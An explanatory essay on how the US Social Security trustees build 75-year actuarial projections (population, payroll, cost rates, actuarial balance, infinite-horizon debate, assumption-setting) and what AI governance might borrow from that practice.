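# What AI governance can learn from 75-year actuarial projections

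## What is a 75-year actuarial projection, and why compare it with AI planning?

A 75-year actuarial projection estimates how much a pension scheme will take in and pay out in each of the next 75 years. Governments use these projections mainly for social insurance, meaning compulsory public schemes that pay pensions or other benefits and get most of their money from contributions on earnings. The fullest record comes from the United States, where the trustees of Social Security, the federal scheme for retired workers, disabled workers and their families, have reported to Congress every year since 1941. Their 2026 report (the Trustees Report) includes projections through 2100.

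Actuaries calculate these projections. *Pension Plan Actuarial Basics for the Nonactuary*, from the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans, describes an actuary as a professional who assesses financial risks "by using mathematics to anticipate the future". A pension plan needs an actuary because nobody knows in advance how much the plan will receive in contributions, earn in interest, owe in benefits or spend on running costs. The foundation advises monitoring the plan routinely and adjusting as necessary.

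People who plan for the risks of artificial intelligence do not maintain a comparable series. Their rules and reports mostly cover the next few days, the next year or the next model, although some of the problems they worry about will take decades to develop. Pension actuaries have long experience in making numerical estimates for distant years, revising them on a schedule and acknowledging how uncertain they are. Some of these practices may be worth borrowing, though they may depend on features of pensions that AI lacks.

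### How a pension promise creates costs 70 years later

Social Security is mainly pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's pensions. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Long-Range Projections* (2021) explains that a traditional company pension sets money aside each year for current workers' future benefits, so its managers can compare its assets with the benefits it owes. They leave future employees out of the calculation because nobody can guarantee that there will be any. A compulsory public scheme can count on new contributors indefinitely, and it depends on them to pay benefits.

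Employees and their employers each pay 6.2 percent of earnings into Social Security, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The money goes into two trust funds, one for retirement and survivors' benefits and one for disability benefits, which pay the benefits and invest any surplus in US government securities. A pure pay-as-you-go scheme would hold just enough in reserve to absorb irregular swings, but Social Security has built up more than that. The Social Security Trustees' *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026) puts the combined reserves at $2.56 trillion at the end of 2025, or about a year and a half of spending. The reserves are shrinking, since the scheme took in $1,449 billion that year and spent $1,609 billion.

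Such a scheme depends most on the number of workers paying in for each person drawing benefits. Without reserves, the contribution rate it needs is the average benefit as a share of average taxable earnings, divided by the number of workers per beneficiary. If the average benefit is 40 percent of average taxable earnings, a scheme with 3.3 workers per beneficiary needs contributions of about 12 percent of earnings. With benefits at the same share of earnings, the rate rises to a little over 15 percent with 2.6 workers per beneficiary and to 21 percent with 1.9.

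Those three ratios are close to the American ones. The Social Security Trustees counted between 3.2 and 3.4 workers per beneficiary from 1974 through 2008 and about 2.6 in 2025, and they project about 1.9 by 2075. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) at Boston College traces the rising cost to the fall in births after the baby boom, from an average of 3.2 children per woman in 1964 to 1.8 in 1974. That fall took roughly half a century to affect Social Security's finances, because the baby boomers are now retiring and the smaller generations born after them are paying for their benefits.

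The same lag appears in the case of a single worker who is 20 in 2026 and turns 65 in 2071. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) estimates that people who reach 65 in that year will live another 23.0 years on average, compared with 13.8 years for people who turned 65 in 1940. That takes this worker to about 2094. Many will live longer than the average, and a surviving spouse may draw benefits for longer still. The agency calculates the pension from the worker's earnings record, so a job that starts this year can affect a payment 68 years from now, even though most of this year's contributions will be spent within months on people who are old today. Nearly everyone who will be working in 2094, when the last of this worker's pension falls due, has yet to be born.

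### Why 75 years

The Social Security Act requires the trustees to report on the past year and the next five, and to include a statement of the funds' "actuarial status". It does not mention 75 years or set any other horizon for that statement. The Social Security Administration (2016) told Congress that assessing actuarial status requires very different methods and assumptions from a short-term estimate, and that it had 45 actuaries and demographers on staff to do this work, along with eight economists and statisticians.

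Before 1965 the trustees projected the scheme's costs indefinitely, assuming that the trends behind them would level off after 85 or 90 years. An outside advisory council reviewed the practice in 1965 and saw no use in presenting estimates "as if they had validity in perpetuity" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). The council proposed 75 years because that span covers the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone in the scheme and was as far ahead as it thought an estimate could have a realistic basis. It added that frequent reassessment would leave time to adjust as experience came in. Switching to 75 years reduced the estimated long-range cost by only about 3 percent. Since 2003 the trustees have again published a figure for the indefinite future, with a warning that it is much less certain.

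So a committee chose the 75-year horizon by judgement, based at least as much on how long the promises last as on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

### Projection and forecast

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, while a projection states what follows if certain conditions hold. For Social Security projections, the main condition is that the law stays as it is. The estimates in the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) assume no further change in statute or regulation.

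This produces some odd-looking numbers. The trustees' "cost" for a future year includes every benefit the law promises, even if the funds could not lawfully pay it in full that year. Their best-known date, 2034, is when the combined reserves of the two trust funds would run out, leaving enough income for 83 percent of promised benefits. But the funds are legally separate, and Congress would have to pass a law before one fund's money could pay the other's benefits. A forecaster would estimate how likely Congress is to step in before tens of millions of pensions drop by a sixth overnight, but the actuaries do not. If Congress raises taxes in 2031 and the reserves never run out, the projection has not failed, and it may well have been the reason for the vote.

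The line between projection and forecast blurs because working out what current law implies requires assumptions about birth rates, death rates, wages and interest rates for the next 75 years. The trustees describe their main set, the intermediate assumptions, as best estimates. These assumptions are forecasts, and anyone can later check them against events. In a Trustees Report, the actuaries therefore hold the law constant and apply it to forecasts about people and the economy.

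The same distinction applies to AI. Asking researchers when machines will outperform people at every job is asking for a forecast. A projection would start from current rules and a stated path for the technology, and work out what would happen if the rules stayed the same.

### When experts cannot agree on the odds

Some uncertainty is manageable. An actuary, for example, cannot predict which of a million 70-year-olds will die this year, but can predict within a narrow margin how many will. Uncertainty is called deep when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

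Pension projections depend on future birth rates, and official forecasters disagree about those even though they can consult the same birth records. The US total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year, was 1.60 in 2024, a record low. *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) gives the trustees' assumption that the rate will rise to 1.75 by 2050. It also reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects a fall to 1.53 by 2035 and little change after that, while the Census Bureau projects a gradual decline to 1.55 by 2100.

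They can still disagree because the records fit more than one explanation. Births to women in their early twenties have dropped steeply since the recession of 2007–09. If those women are postponing children rather than forgoing them, the rate should recover as they reach their thirties, much as it did after 1976. The actuaries mention the possibility of delay, but they also cite surveys in which women expect fewer births than before, and it will take a couple of decades of data to settle the matter. The disagreement is still fairly mild, because the trustees' assumptions range only from 1.40 at the most pessimistic to 2.10 at the most optimistic, everyone accepts the same unit of measurement, and an actuary can work out how any rate in between would affect the scheme.

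One AI example is the possibility that people permanently lose control of a highly capable AI system. Researchers disagree about how this could happen, and some doubt that it could. There is no series of past cases from which to estimate a frequency. Researchers also differ by decades over when systems that capable might arrive. Even if they agreed on the odds, they would still disagree about values, because people weigh a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe against large and likely benefits in very different ways. Loss of control therefore meets every part of the definition, while fertility mainly meets the parts about the model and the probabilities.

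### What AI governance plans for, and how far ahead

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and institutions through which people try to steer how AI is developed and used. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

AI planning covers three kinds of harm. People can misuse a model, for instance to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. A system can cause unintended damage, from bad medical advice to the loss of control just described. Other harms build up slowly across a society, as when an occupation disappears or a few companies or governments gain unusual power.

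AI governance instruments work over short periods. A developer that must report a serious incident typically has days to do it, and outside audits, where the law requires them, are annual. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them, and they revise it as new models arrive. These short periods make sense because a report on a security breach is most useful in the first week, and a test designed for last year's model may miss what this year's can do.

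Several questions that AI raises do not fit those clocks, though:

- A regulator founded now will probably still be at work in the 2050s, with powers and a budget that legislators chose for the systems of the 2020s.
- Liability has a long tail. Harm can surface years after a developer released a model, perhaps after the company has folded, and somebody has to hold the money to pay for it.
- Dangerous capabilities spread. What only a handful of laboratories can do today may later be cheap and common, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) nobody can recall every copy.
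- Careers last for decades. The 20-year-old in the pension example will be looking for work until about 2070.

The two subjects already overlap on that last point. In *Social Security Actuarial Status*, a set of slides for actuaries, the Social Security Administration (2026) shows trends in employment by occupation and asks whether AI adoption might change them.

Despite the short timeframes, many people in AI governance think about the long run, in essays, scenarios and surveys. But the field lacks a public account of it that a named body must update every year, using stated assumptions that readers can compare with last year's.

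### Can the practice carry over?

When the trustees wrote their *First Report of the Board of Trustees* (1941), they had only six months of monthly benefit payments to go on, and a world war was under way. They called specific long-run estimates so unreliable that they could indicate "only the general course". They still offered two illustrative curves, with benefits overtaking contributions within about 20 years on one and within 35 on the other. Their figures stopped at 1990. The trustees sent the report as a letter to the leaders of Congress, and nobody published it at the time. The 75-year horizon came a quarter of a century later, and much of the present apparatus later still. This example counts against the argument that AI is too new and too poorly measured for long-range projections.

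But the trustees of 1941 had the great advantage that everyone who would turn 65 by 1990 was already alive and could be counted. Benefits followed a formula set in law. Errors would take years to accumulate, so the trustees could assure Congress that a long-term deficit would be "apparent well in advance" and that moderate changes would then be enough to deal with it. AI planners have no population to count and no formula to apply, and the abilities of the systems they study can change a great deal from one annual report to the next. Some of the harms they fear might give decades of warning, as an ageing population does, but others might give none.

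## How is a 75-year projection calculated?

The Social Security actuaries first project the population, then the number of workers and their earnings, then the number of beneficiaries and their benefits, and finally the income, cost and reserves of the trust funds in each year. Each step uses the results of the one before it, along with assumptions that the trustees set annually. One set of models covers the first 10 years and follows recent trends closely, and another covers the remaining 65.

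### From population to payroll

The projection starts with a count of the population by age and sex. For each following year, the actuaries make everyone a year older, subtract the people who die or emigrate, and add babies and immigrants. They calculate births from a separate birth rate for women at each age from 14 to 49. Death rates differ by age, sex and cause of death, and under the intermediate assumptions the overall rate, adjusted for the population's age and sex, falls by about 0.73 percent a year. Net immigration adds an average of 1.14 million people a year. According to the Social Security Trustees, every key input reaches a long-run value, called the ultimate assumption, within 25 years. The actuaries keep that value for the rest of the period, so the last 50 years of the projection mostly follow from values that are already fixed.

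The actuaries derive the labour force from the population, by age, sex, marital status and whether people have children at home, and subtract the unemployed. A covered worker is anyone who earns something during the year in a job that Social Security covers. There are about 184.8 million covered workers in 2026 and a projected 199.4 million in 2100, an increase of only 8 percent.

Average earnings grow with output per hour, hours worked, prices, and the share of labour costs that workers receive as earnings and not, for instance, as health insurance. For the years after 2035, the Social Security Trustees assume annual changes of 1.63 percent in output per hour, −0.05 percent in weekly hours, 2.05 percent in the general price level and −0.09 percent in the earnings share. Compounding the four gives the growth of average earnings:

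1.0163 × 0.9995 × 1.0205 × 0.9991 ≈ 1.0357

Nominal earnings grow by 3.57 percent a year. Consumer prices, which the trustees measure with a different index, rise by 2.4 percent, so real earnings grow by about 1.14 percent. The actuaries then leave out earnings above the contribution ceiling, which are between a sixth and a fifth of the total. After some small adjustments, the rest is taxable payroll, the total earnings on which people owe contributions. The actuaries state most of their results as percentages of taxable payroll because a dollar amount for 2090 means little to a reader in 2026.

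### From workers to beneficiaries

Workers qualify for a pension by collecting credits, one for each $1,890 they earn in 2026, up to four a year. Most future pensioners are still collecting credits or haven't started, so the actuaries simulate their careers. They generate 30,000 work histories for each sex and year of birth, in which people who have worked steadily in recent years are more likely to work the following year. The Social Security Trustees estimate that 90.5 percent of 62-year-olds had enough credits at the end of 2025. They project that this will fall to 88.0 percent at the end of 2100, because temporary or unlawfully present immigrants, who are less likely to have earnings on record, will make up a growing share of residents.

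Next the actuaries estimate how many qualified people claim at each age from 62, the earliest possible, to 70, when nearly everyone has claimed and waiting no longer raises the pension. For disabled workers, they start with the 7.1 million people on the rolls at the end of 2025, then each year add new awards and subtract those who die, recover or reach retirement age. To count the people who will draw on a husband's or wife's record, they multiply the number of married people aged 62 and over by the probabilities that the earner is at least 62, has enough credits and has claimed, and that the spouse has no pension of their own.

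The law sets the size of a new pension. The agency restates a worker's past earnings at roughly current wage levels and averages them by month. The basic pension is 90 percent of the lowest slice of that average, 32 percent of the next slice and 15 percent of the rest. The boundaries between the slices rise with average wages, so new pensions tend to keep pace with earnings. After a pension starts, it rises only with consumer prices. To project pensions for people who have not yet retired, the actuaries start with the earnings records of a tenth of the workers who first claimed a retirement pension in 2022 and adjust them for later earnings patterns.

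For each type of benefit, actuaries multiply the number of beneficiaries by the average payment to get the amount due. Benefits make up 99 percent of the programme's cost, and most of the rest goes on administration and a settlement with the separate railroad pension scheme.

### The cost rate

A year's cost as a percentage of that year's taxable payroll is the cost rate. Like the contribution rate in a scheme without reserves, it depends on the level of benefits and the number of workers per beneficiary. The Social Security Trustees describe it as essentially the product of two ratios:

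cost rate = (beneficiaries ÷ workers) × (average benefit ÷ average taxable earnings)

In 2026 there are 71.3 million beneficiaries and 184.8 million workers, or 38.6 beneficiaries per 100 workers, and the cost rate is 15.37 percent. Dividing 15.37 by 38.6 gives about 0.40 for the second ratio, the benefit ratio, the same level assumed in the earlier pay-as-you-go example. If the benefit ratio stayed the same and beneficiaries rose to 50 per 100 workers, the cost rate would be about 20 percent.

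That is close to what the Social Security Trustees (2026) project for the end of the century, although with slightly more beneficiaries and slightly smaller benefits. The last column below is their cost rate divided by their ratio of beneficiaries to workers.

| Year | Workers (millions) | Beneficiaries (millions) | Beneficiaries per 100 workers | Cost rate (%) | Implied benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
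| 2026 | 184.8 | 71.3 | 38.6 | 15.37 | 0.40 |
| 2040 | 191.7 | 84.2 | 43.9 | 16.2 | 0.37 |
| 2085 | 196.1 | 105.5 | 53.8 | 20.45 | 0.38 |
| 2100 | 199.4 | 105.4 | 52.9 | 20.02 | 0.38 |

With an unchanged benefit ratio, the cost rate in 2100 would be about 21 percent. Nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes before 2040, probably because the trustees expect real wages to grow unusually fast until 2035, by 1.76 percent a year, while pensions already being paid rise only with prices. After 2040 the benefit ratio hardly changes, and the cost rate follows the age structure of the population. This makes the projection easier to check than a reader might expect from its long list of inputs. Anyone who doubts the figure for 2085 can ask whether there will be 54 beneficiaries for every 100 workers, which depends mostly on births, deaths and migration.

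### Income, reserves and the depletion dates

Income is much simpler to project, because the law fixes the combined employer and employee contribution rate at 12.4 percent. Most of the remaining income, apart from interest, comes from the income tax that some beneficiaries pay on their benefits. This revenue gradually grows because Congress has never raised the income thresholds for that tax. The Social Security Trustees project income without interest at 12.91 percent of taxable payroll in 2026 and 13.45 percent in 2100. Over that period, the gap between income and cost widens from about 2.5 percent of payroll to about 6.6 percent.

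The reserves cover the gap between income and cost until they run out. Reserves at the end of each year equal reserves at the start, plus income including interest, minus cost. For 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) gives opening reserves of $2,561 billion, income of $1,493 billion and cost of $1,697 billion, which leaves $2,358 billion. The actuaries repeat this calculation for every later year. The combined reserves fall from 151 percent of a year's cost at the start of 2026 to 92 percent at the start of 2029, 40 percent in 2032 and 7 percent in 2034, and run out in the third quarter of 2034.

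The combined date assumes that the two trust funds could share their money. The retirement and survivors' fund alone runs out in the fourth quarter of 2032, and its continuing income would then pay 78 percent of promised benefits, falling to 62 percent by 2100. The disability fund lasts all 75 years. For the two together, the payable share falls from 83 percent in 2034 to 65 percent in 2100. (This is lower than the 67 percent found by dividing income by cost in 2100, because smaller benefits would also bring in less income tax.) The economist Alicia Munnell (2026) calculates in *Social Security's Financial Outlook* that if the retirement fund runs out in 2032, the pension of a typical person retiring at 65 would fall at once from about 36 percent of previous earnings to about 29 percent.

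### One figure for 75 years

Depletion dates show when the money runs out but not how large the shortfall is. To measure that, the actuaries combine all 75 years into a single figure, the actuarial balance. Money available sooner can earn interest, so before adding up the yearly gaps they discount each future amount to its present value, the sum that would grow into that amount if invested today. The trustees assume long-run inflation of 2.4 percent and interest 2.3 percent above inflation, or about 4.8 percent a year in total. At that rate, 63 cents grows into a dollar in 10 years, and 3 cents does so in 75.

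Distant years still matter a good deal to the result, because payroll grows too. On the trustees' figures, a gap of 1 percent of payroll in 2100 counts a little over half as much as the same gap in 2026. The formula is:

actuarial balance = (opening reserves + PV of income − PV of cost − PV of closing reserve) ÷ PV of taxable payroll

PV stands for present value. Income here excludes interest, since discounting already allows for it. The closing reserve is a target of one year's cost, which the scheme should still hold when the 75 years are over. The 2026 figures are these:

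| Item | Present value ($ billion) | Percent of taxable payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Opening reserves | 2,561 | 0.37 |
| Income, 2026–2100 | 91,867 | 13.31 |
| Cost, 2026–2100 | −123,731 | −17.92 |
| Shortfall | −29,303 | −4.24 |
| Closing reserve of one year's cost | −1,243 | −0.18 |
| Actuarial balance | −30,546 | −4.42 |

Dividing $30,546 billion by the present value of taxable payroll over the period, $690,396 billion, gives the actuarial deficit of 4.42 percent. Munnell prefers this percentage to the dollar total, which looks frightening until it is compared with payroll. She explains that if contributions rose immediately by 4.42 percentage points, split equally between employees and employers, the scheme could pay full benefits through 2100 and end with a year's costs in reserve.

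Without the closing reserve, a slightly smaller increase would be enough. The Social Security Trustees calculate that raising the contribution rate from 12.40 to 16.65 percent in 2026 would keep the scheme solvent until the end of 2100. Cutting all benefits by 25.2 percent would do the same, as would cutting them by 30.3 percent for new claimants only. If Congress waited until 2034, the contribution rate would have to rise to 17.30 percent, or the cut for all beneficiaries to 28.5 percent, because the change would be spread over fewer years of payroll and benefits.

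### Why the balance worsens as the window moves

A 75-year window covers the remaining lifetimes of people already in the scheme. It is also long enough to show the full effect of a change in the law, as Stephen Goss, then the agency's chief actuary, noted in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service. A new benefit formula that applies only to people who are now 20 or younger will not reach every pensioner until the 2090s.

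The switch to 75 years in 1965 changed the estimated cost so little because the actuaries of the time assumed constant wages and prices and expected costs to be flat in the distant future. The years they cut off therefore looked much like the years they kept. Now the gaps projected for the last years of the window are among the largest. The next report will drop 2026, with its gap of about 2.5 percent of payroll, and add 2101, when the gap will probably be close to the 6.6 percent projected for 2100.

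The 75-year period moves forward one year with each report. If nothing else had changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the deficit would still have risen from 3.82 to 3.89 percent of payroll, because the actuaries added 2100 and discounted everything to a date one year later. These small increases accumulate, and Munnell attributes more than half of the deterioration since 1983 to them. She also points out that the next report would show a new deficit even after a reform that exactly closed the 75-year gap. A 75-year fix will be more or less permanent only once the ratio of retirees to workers stabilizes.

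*2026 Trustees Report Issued* (2026), a post on the retirement-planning blog How Much Can I Afford to Spend in Retirement, calls this effect "Valuation Date Creep" and considers it a defect in the measure. It argues that, by ordinary actuarial standards, a scheme's funded status should stay the same from year to year if all the assumptions come true and neither they nor the benefits change. Over the present window, Social Security's income and reserves cover 75.6 percent of its cost and closing reserve, but that share will fall as costlier years enter the window. The objection is sound, though it applies more to how the figure is used than to the arithmetic. The trustees publish the 0.07-point effect on a separate line and warn that summary measures can lead to "policy prescriptions that do not achieve sustainable solvency".

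The trustees define sustainable solvency as reserves that stay above zero throughout the 75 years and are stable or rising relative to yearly cost at the end. The disability fund meets this test, with reserves projected to grow from 132 percent of a year's cost in 2026 to 862 percent at the start of 2101. The scheme as a whole fails it, and would still fail if Congress raised the contribution rate to 16.65 percent. Reserves would then grow for some decades while income exceeded cost, but they would later shrink and be gone in 2100, when cost would exceed income by about 2.3 percent of payroll.

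Something similar happened after Congress reformed the scheme in 1983. The trustees' report for that year showed the scheme in balance over 75 years. The same blog later recounted (How Much Can I Afford to Spend in Retirement, 2025) that the report also projected a large fund that would build up in the first half of the period and run out shortly after the period ended. Some members of Congress were surprised. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* argues that anyone who understood actuarial balance could have foreseen this "roller coaster". The balance adds early surpluses to late deficits, so readers can't tell from a total of zero which come first.

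### The dispute over the infinite horizon

Another response to the moving window is to remove its end date. The trustees do this in their estimate for the indefinite future, revived in 2003, which assumes that current law and the trends of the 75-year projection continue forever. The endless series of deficits has a finite value because discounting reduces the distant ones towards zero. In 2026 the Social Security Trustees put the shortfall at $71.9 trillion, of which $42.6 trillion arises after 2100. The total shortfall is 5.7 percent of taxable payroll over the same endless period, compared with 4.24 percent for the 75 years. To close the gap immediately, Congress would have to raise the contribution rate to about 18.1 percent.

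*Social Security and the Infinite Future*, a post on the blog Angry Bear that opposes the infinite-horizon measure, names the economists Jagadeesh Gokhale and Kent Smetters as its leading advocates and connects it with their interest in fairness between generations. The first argument for the measure is that a 75-year total includes some workers' contributions but omits most of the pensions those contributions earn. Someone who starts work in 2070, for example, will pay contributions for 30 years inside the present window and draw a pension almost entirely outside it. An infinite horizon includes both. It also has no end date to move, so a reform that balanced the scheme on this measure would not fall back into deficit just because a year had passed.

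The longer horizon also lets the actuaries divide the shortfall between generations. People who have died and everyone now aged 15 or over account for $54.9 trillion of it, because the scheme has paid or promised them more than they have paid or will pay in. Younger people and those not yet born account for the other $17.0 trillion. Past and present members are therefore leaving about three quarters of the shortfall to others, which the 75-year figure cannot show. In 2003, a panel of outside experts reviewing the trustees' methods welcomed the new estimates and asked for the infinite-horizon shortfall to be more prominent.

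Actuaries, who produce these numbers, objected to the new measures. In a letter to the trustees and their advisory board, the American Academy of Actuaries (2003) wrote that the measures offered "little if any useful information" and were likely to mislead people without technical training. It argued that even 75-year projections are extremely uncertain. An actuary in 1928 who tried to project conditions in 2003 would probably have missed the Great Depression, the Second World War, the baby boom and the movement of women into paid work.

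The letter also described how reasonable assumptions can produce implausible results when they have no end date. If people live longer and longer but retire at the same ages, the typical worker will one day draw a pension for more years than they spent paying in. No scheme could afford that at today's contribution rate, but it is hard to believe that nobody would work longer in response. The 2003 panel had avoided endless gains in life expectancy by assuming that death rates would eventually stop falling, but the academy knew of no evidence for that. Finally, the academy objected to stating the shortfall in dollars, then $10.5 trillion. That figure grows with interest every year even when events go exactly as the trustees expected, so the public would see a problem getting worse when it was not.

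That complaint does not apply to the percentage of payroll, which the academy agreed would stay roughly constant. The 2026 report contains a more recent reason to be wary of the dollar figure. The trustees lowered their assumptions about fertility and immigration, and the infinite-horizon shortfall fell from $72.8 trillion to $71.9 trillion but rose from 5.2 to 5.7 percent of payroll. A child not born in 2030 would have started work in about 2050 and drawn a pension only from the 2090s. Within 75 years, lower fertility therefore reduces contributions but saves very little in pensions. Over an infinite horizon it saves the pensions as well, and the dollar gap shrinks because the whole scheme is smaller, although the remaining gap is harder for the smaller workforce to pay for.

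The objection about runaway assumptions is stronger. The trustees say that yearly shortfalls keep rising slowly after the reserves run out because people live longer, so part of the 5.7 percent depends on lifespans increasing without limit while the retirement age stays fixed. The objection about uncertainty is weaker, because not knowing what will happen after 2100 doesn't justify planning as if nothing will be owed then. The academy did accept one use for an infinite projection, which was to check whether a trend visible at the end of the 75 years eventually reverses.

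The trustees still publish the infinite-horizon estimate in an appendix. When they gave it its own appendix in 2014, Social Security Works (2015), a group that campaigns for the programme, objected even to that and called the figure highly misleading. The sustainable solvency test addresses the main worry of the estimate's supporters, that a repair might not last, without needing a total over an infinite horizon. But *How Much Can I Afford to Spend in Retirement* criticises the trustees for defining the test without publishing an estimate of what it would cost to meet it.

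## How are assumptions chosen for years no one can foresee?

The projection needs a value for every input in every year to 2100. For most inputs, the Social Security Trustees start from recent data and move over a transition period to an ultimate assumption. This is a long-run average, and they expect actual figures to fluctuate around it. They assume no recessions after 2035 because complete economic cycles hardly affect the long-range result.

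Some transitions take two years and others take 25. The table gives examples from the intermediate assumptions, which the trustees settled in February 2026. The actuaries explain the economic assumptions in the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026).

| Input | Recent figure | Ultimate assumption | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
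| Consumer price inflation | 2.59% (2025) | 2.4% | 2028 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.80% a year (2019–25) | 1.63% a year | 2032 |
| Interest on new trust fund bonds, after inflation | −1.87% (2020–24) | 2.3% | 2045 |
| Total fertility rate | 1.59 (2025) | 1.75 | 2050 |
| Annual fall in death rates | 0.44% (2009–24) | 0.71% | 2050 |

Several of these ultimate values differ greatly from recent experience. After inflation, long-term government bonds paid an average of 2.43 percent a year from 1969 to 2019, but only 0.85 percent from 2007 to 2019, and they lost money after that. The trustees assume the rate will rise back to 2.3 percent over about 20 years. They are treating the longer record as a better guide to the late 21st century than the past decade or two.

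### How fast output per hour will grow

The actuaries calculate the ultimate growth rate of productivity, or output per hour worked, from separate rates for each sector of the economy. They weight each rate by the sector's share of GDP.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Assumed growth (% a year) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business outside farming | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Farming | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
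| Households | 0.07 | 1.63 | 0.11 |
| Government and non-profit institutions | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole economy | 1.00 | | 1.63 |

In one line, the calculation is 2.00 × 0.76 + 1.63 × 0.07 ≈ 1.63. The answer also appears as an input because the actuaries assume that the household sector keeps pace with everything else. They assume this because household output is mostly the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, and nobody works any hours to produce it. The calculation is not circular, since leaving households out gives the same result (1.52 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.63).

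The assumption of zero productivity growth for government and non-profit institutions comes from the way statisticians measure their output. Public schools and charities don't sell most of what they produce, so statisticians value it in the national accounts at what it costs to provide. An hour of a teacher's work therefore counts as the same amount of output every year, no matter how much the teaching improves.

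The actuaries based the 2.00 percent for private business on past growth. Output per hour in that sector grew by 1.88 percent a year from 1969 to 2019, which they took as their starting point, and by 2.03 percent a year from 1959 to 2024, which persuaded them to go a little higher. They average over 50 to 65 years because productivity growth can stay high or low for a decade or more. For the whole economy, it averaged 2.78 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.28 percent from then until 1995, 2.48 percent over the next 10 years and 1.36 percent from 2005 to 2024. Averaging over only one of those periods would mean projecting its growth rate for the rest of the century. But data from more than about 65 years ago are worse, since the agency that compiles the national accounts adopted modern sampling methods only in 1948 and took a few more years to start checking income against output.

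A long average can also include gains that nobody can repeat. Farming's share of all hours worked fell from 3.7 percent in 1974 to 1.4 percent in 2024. Farm work produces less per hour than the average job, so this shift raised productivity across the economy. It can't happen again on the same scale, because a share of 1.4 percent can't fall by another 2.3 points. The actuaries leave such gains out by projecting each sector separately and holding its share fixed. They accept that workers will keep moving between sectors but see no way to predict the direction.

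Other forecasters expect quite different growth in output per hour. The Social Security Administration lists the Congressional Budget Office's forecast as 1.32 percent a year from 2035 to 2055, just below the trustees' pessimistic assumption of 1.33 percent. The White House budget office expects 2.41 percent in 2035, well above the trustees' optimistic 1.93 percent. If growth were 1.63 percent a year instead of 1.32 percent from 2035 to 2100, output per hour would end up about 22 percent higher. The actuaries consider the pace of innovation, including the effect of AI, extremely hard to foresee, so they rely on the long-term average.

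### How fast death rates will fall

Mortality requires many more decisions, because the actuaries project it separately by age and cause of death. Three researchers at Harvard and Dartmouth, Kashin, King and Soneji, in *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), describe the procedure in use at the time:

1. The actuaries measured how fast the death rate had been falling for each combination of age group, sex and cause.
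2. They applied that historical rate of decline to the first two years of the projection. If deaths from a cause had been rising, they used three quarters of the trend.
3. Over the next 23 years they moved the rate of decline, in equal steps, to an ultimate rate that they had chosen by judgement.
4. They kept the ultimate rate for the last 50 years.
5. They added up the causes, checked whether total death rates followed a plausible pattern across ages, and changed some of the ultimate rates if they did not.

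For a year *i* in the transition, the rate of decline is:

rate in year *i* = historical rate + (ultimate rate − historical rate) × (*i* − 2) ÷ 23

Suppose the death rate from some disease has been falling by 0.5 percent a year and the ultimate rate of decline is 1.5 percent. In year 14 the decline would be 0.5 + 1.0 × 12 ÷ 23, or about 1.02 percent, and the actuaries would multiply the previous year's death rate by 0.9898.

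The actuaries had to choose 210 ultimate rates, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three sets of assumptions. In 2012 they cut the causes to five, which left 150 rates. Kashin and colleagues argue that nobody can keep so many linked choices consistent by judgement alone. They found an official projection in which men in their early fifties eventually became less likely to die of heart disease than men in their late forties, which makes no biological sense.

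The procedure for 2026 needs far fewer choices. The Social Security Administration now uses six causes of death and five age groups, with the same ultimate rates for men and women. The actuaries divide the intermediate rates by three to get the low-cost rates and double them to get the high-cost rates, so they need to choose only 30 rates and two multipliers. They measure historical trends over 12 years, 2009 to 2019 plus 2024, and leave out 2020 to 2023 so that the pandemic does not distort the projection. The complaint about the number of choices therefore mostly no longer applies, but each of the 30 rates is still a judgement. The rates for men aged 65 to 84 are an example. Each figure is the annual percentage fall in the death rate from one cause, so a negative figure means that the rate rose.

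| Cause of death | 1979–2024 | 2014–2024 | Assumed from 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 2.52 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| Cancer | 1.13 | 2.04 | 0.9 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.71 | 2.18 | 0.3 |
| Violence and accidents | 0.04 | −2.11 | 0.5 |
| Dementia | −6.01 | −0.58 | 0.1 |
| All other causes | −0.42 | −1.15 | 0.3 |
| All causes together | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Death rates in the last three groups have been rising, but the trustees assume that all of them will eventually fall. They doubt that the increase in deaths from violence and accidents, a category that includes drug overdoses and suicides, can continue indefinitely. They assume modest progress against dementia over 75 years, although the government researchers they consulted were pessimistic. They expect slower progress against lung disease than in the past decade, because the benefits of people quitting smoking will diminish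 while the effects of obesity grow.

The actuaries describe the medical advice behind these rates as largely informal, but they compare the rates with estimates for 2009 to 2040 from a 2016 study by Johns Hopkins University researchers. For people aged 85 and over, the two sets are close for cancer and lung disease but differ for cardiovascular disease. The trustees assume an ultimate decline of 1.5 percent a year, while the Johns Hopkins researchers expected 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

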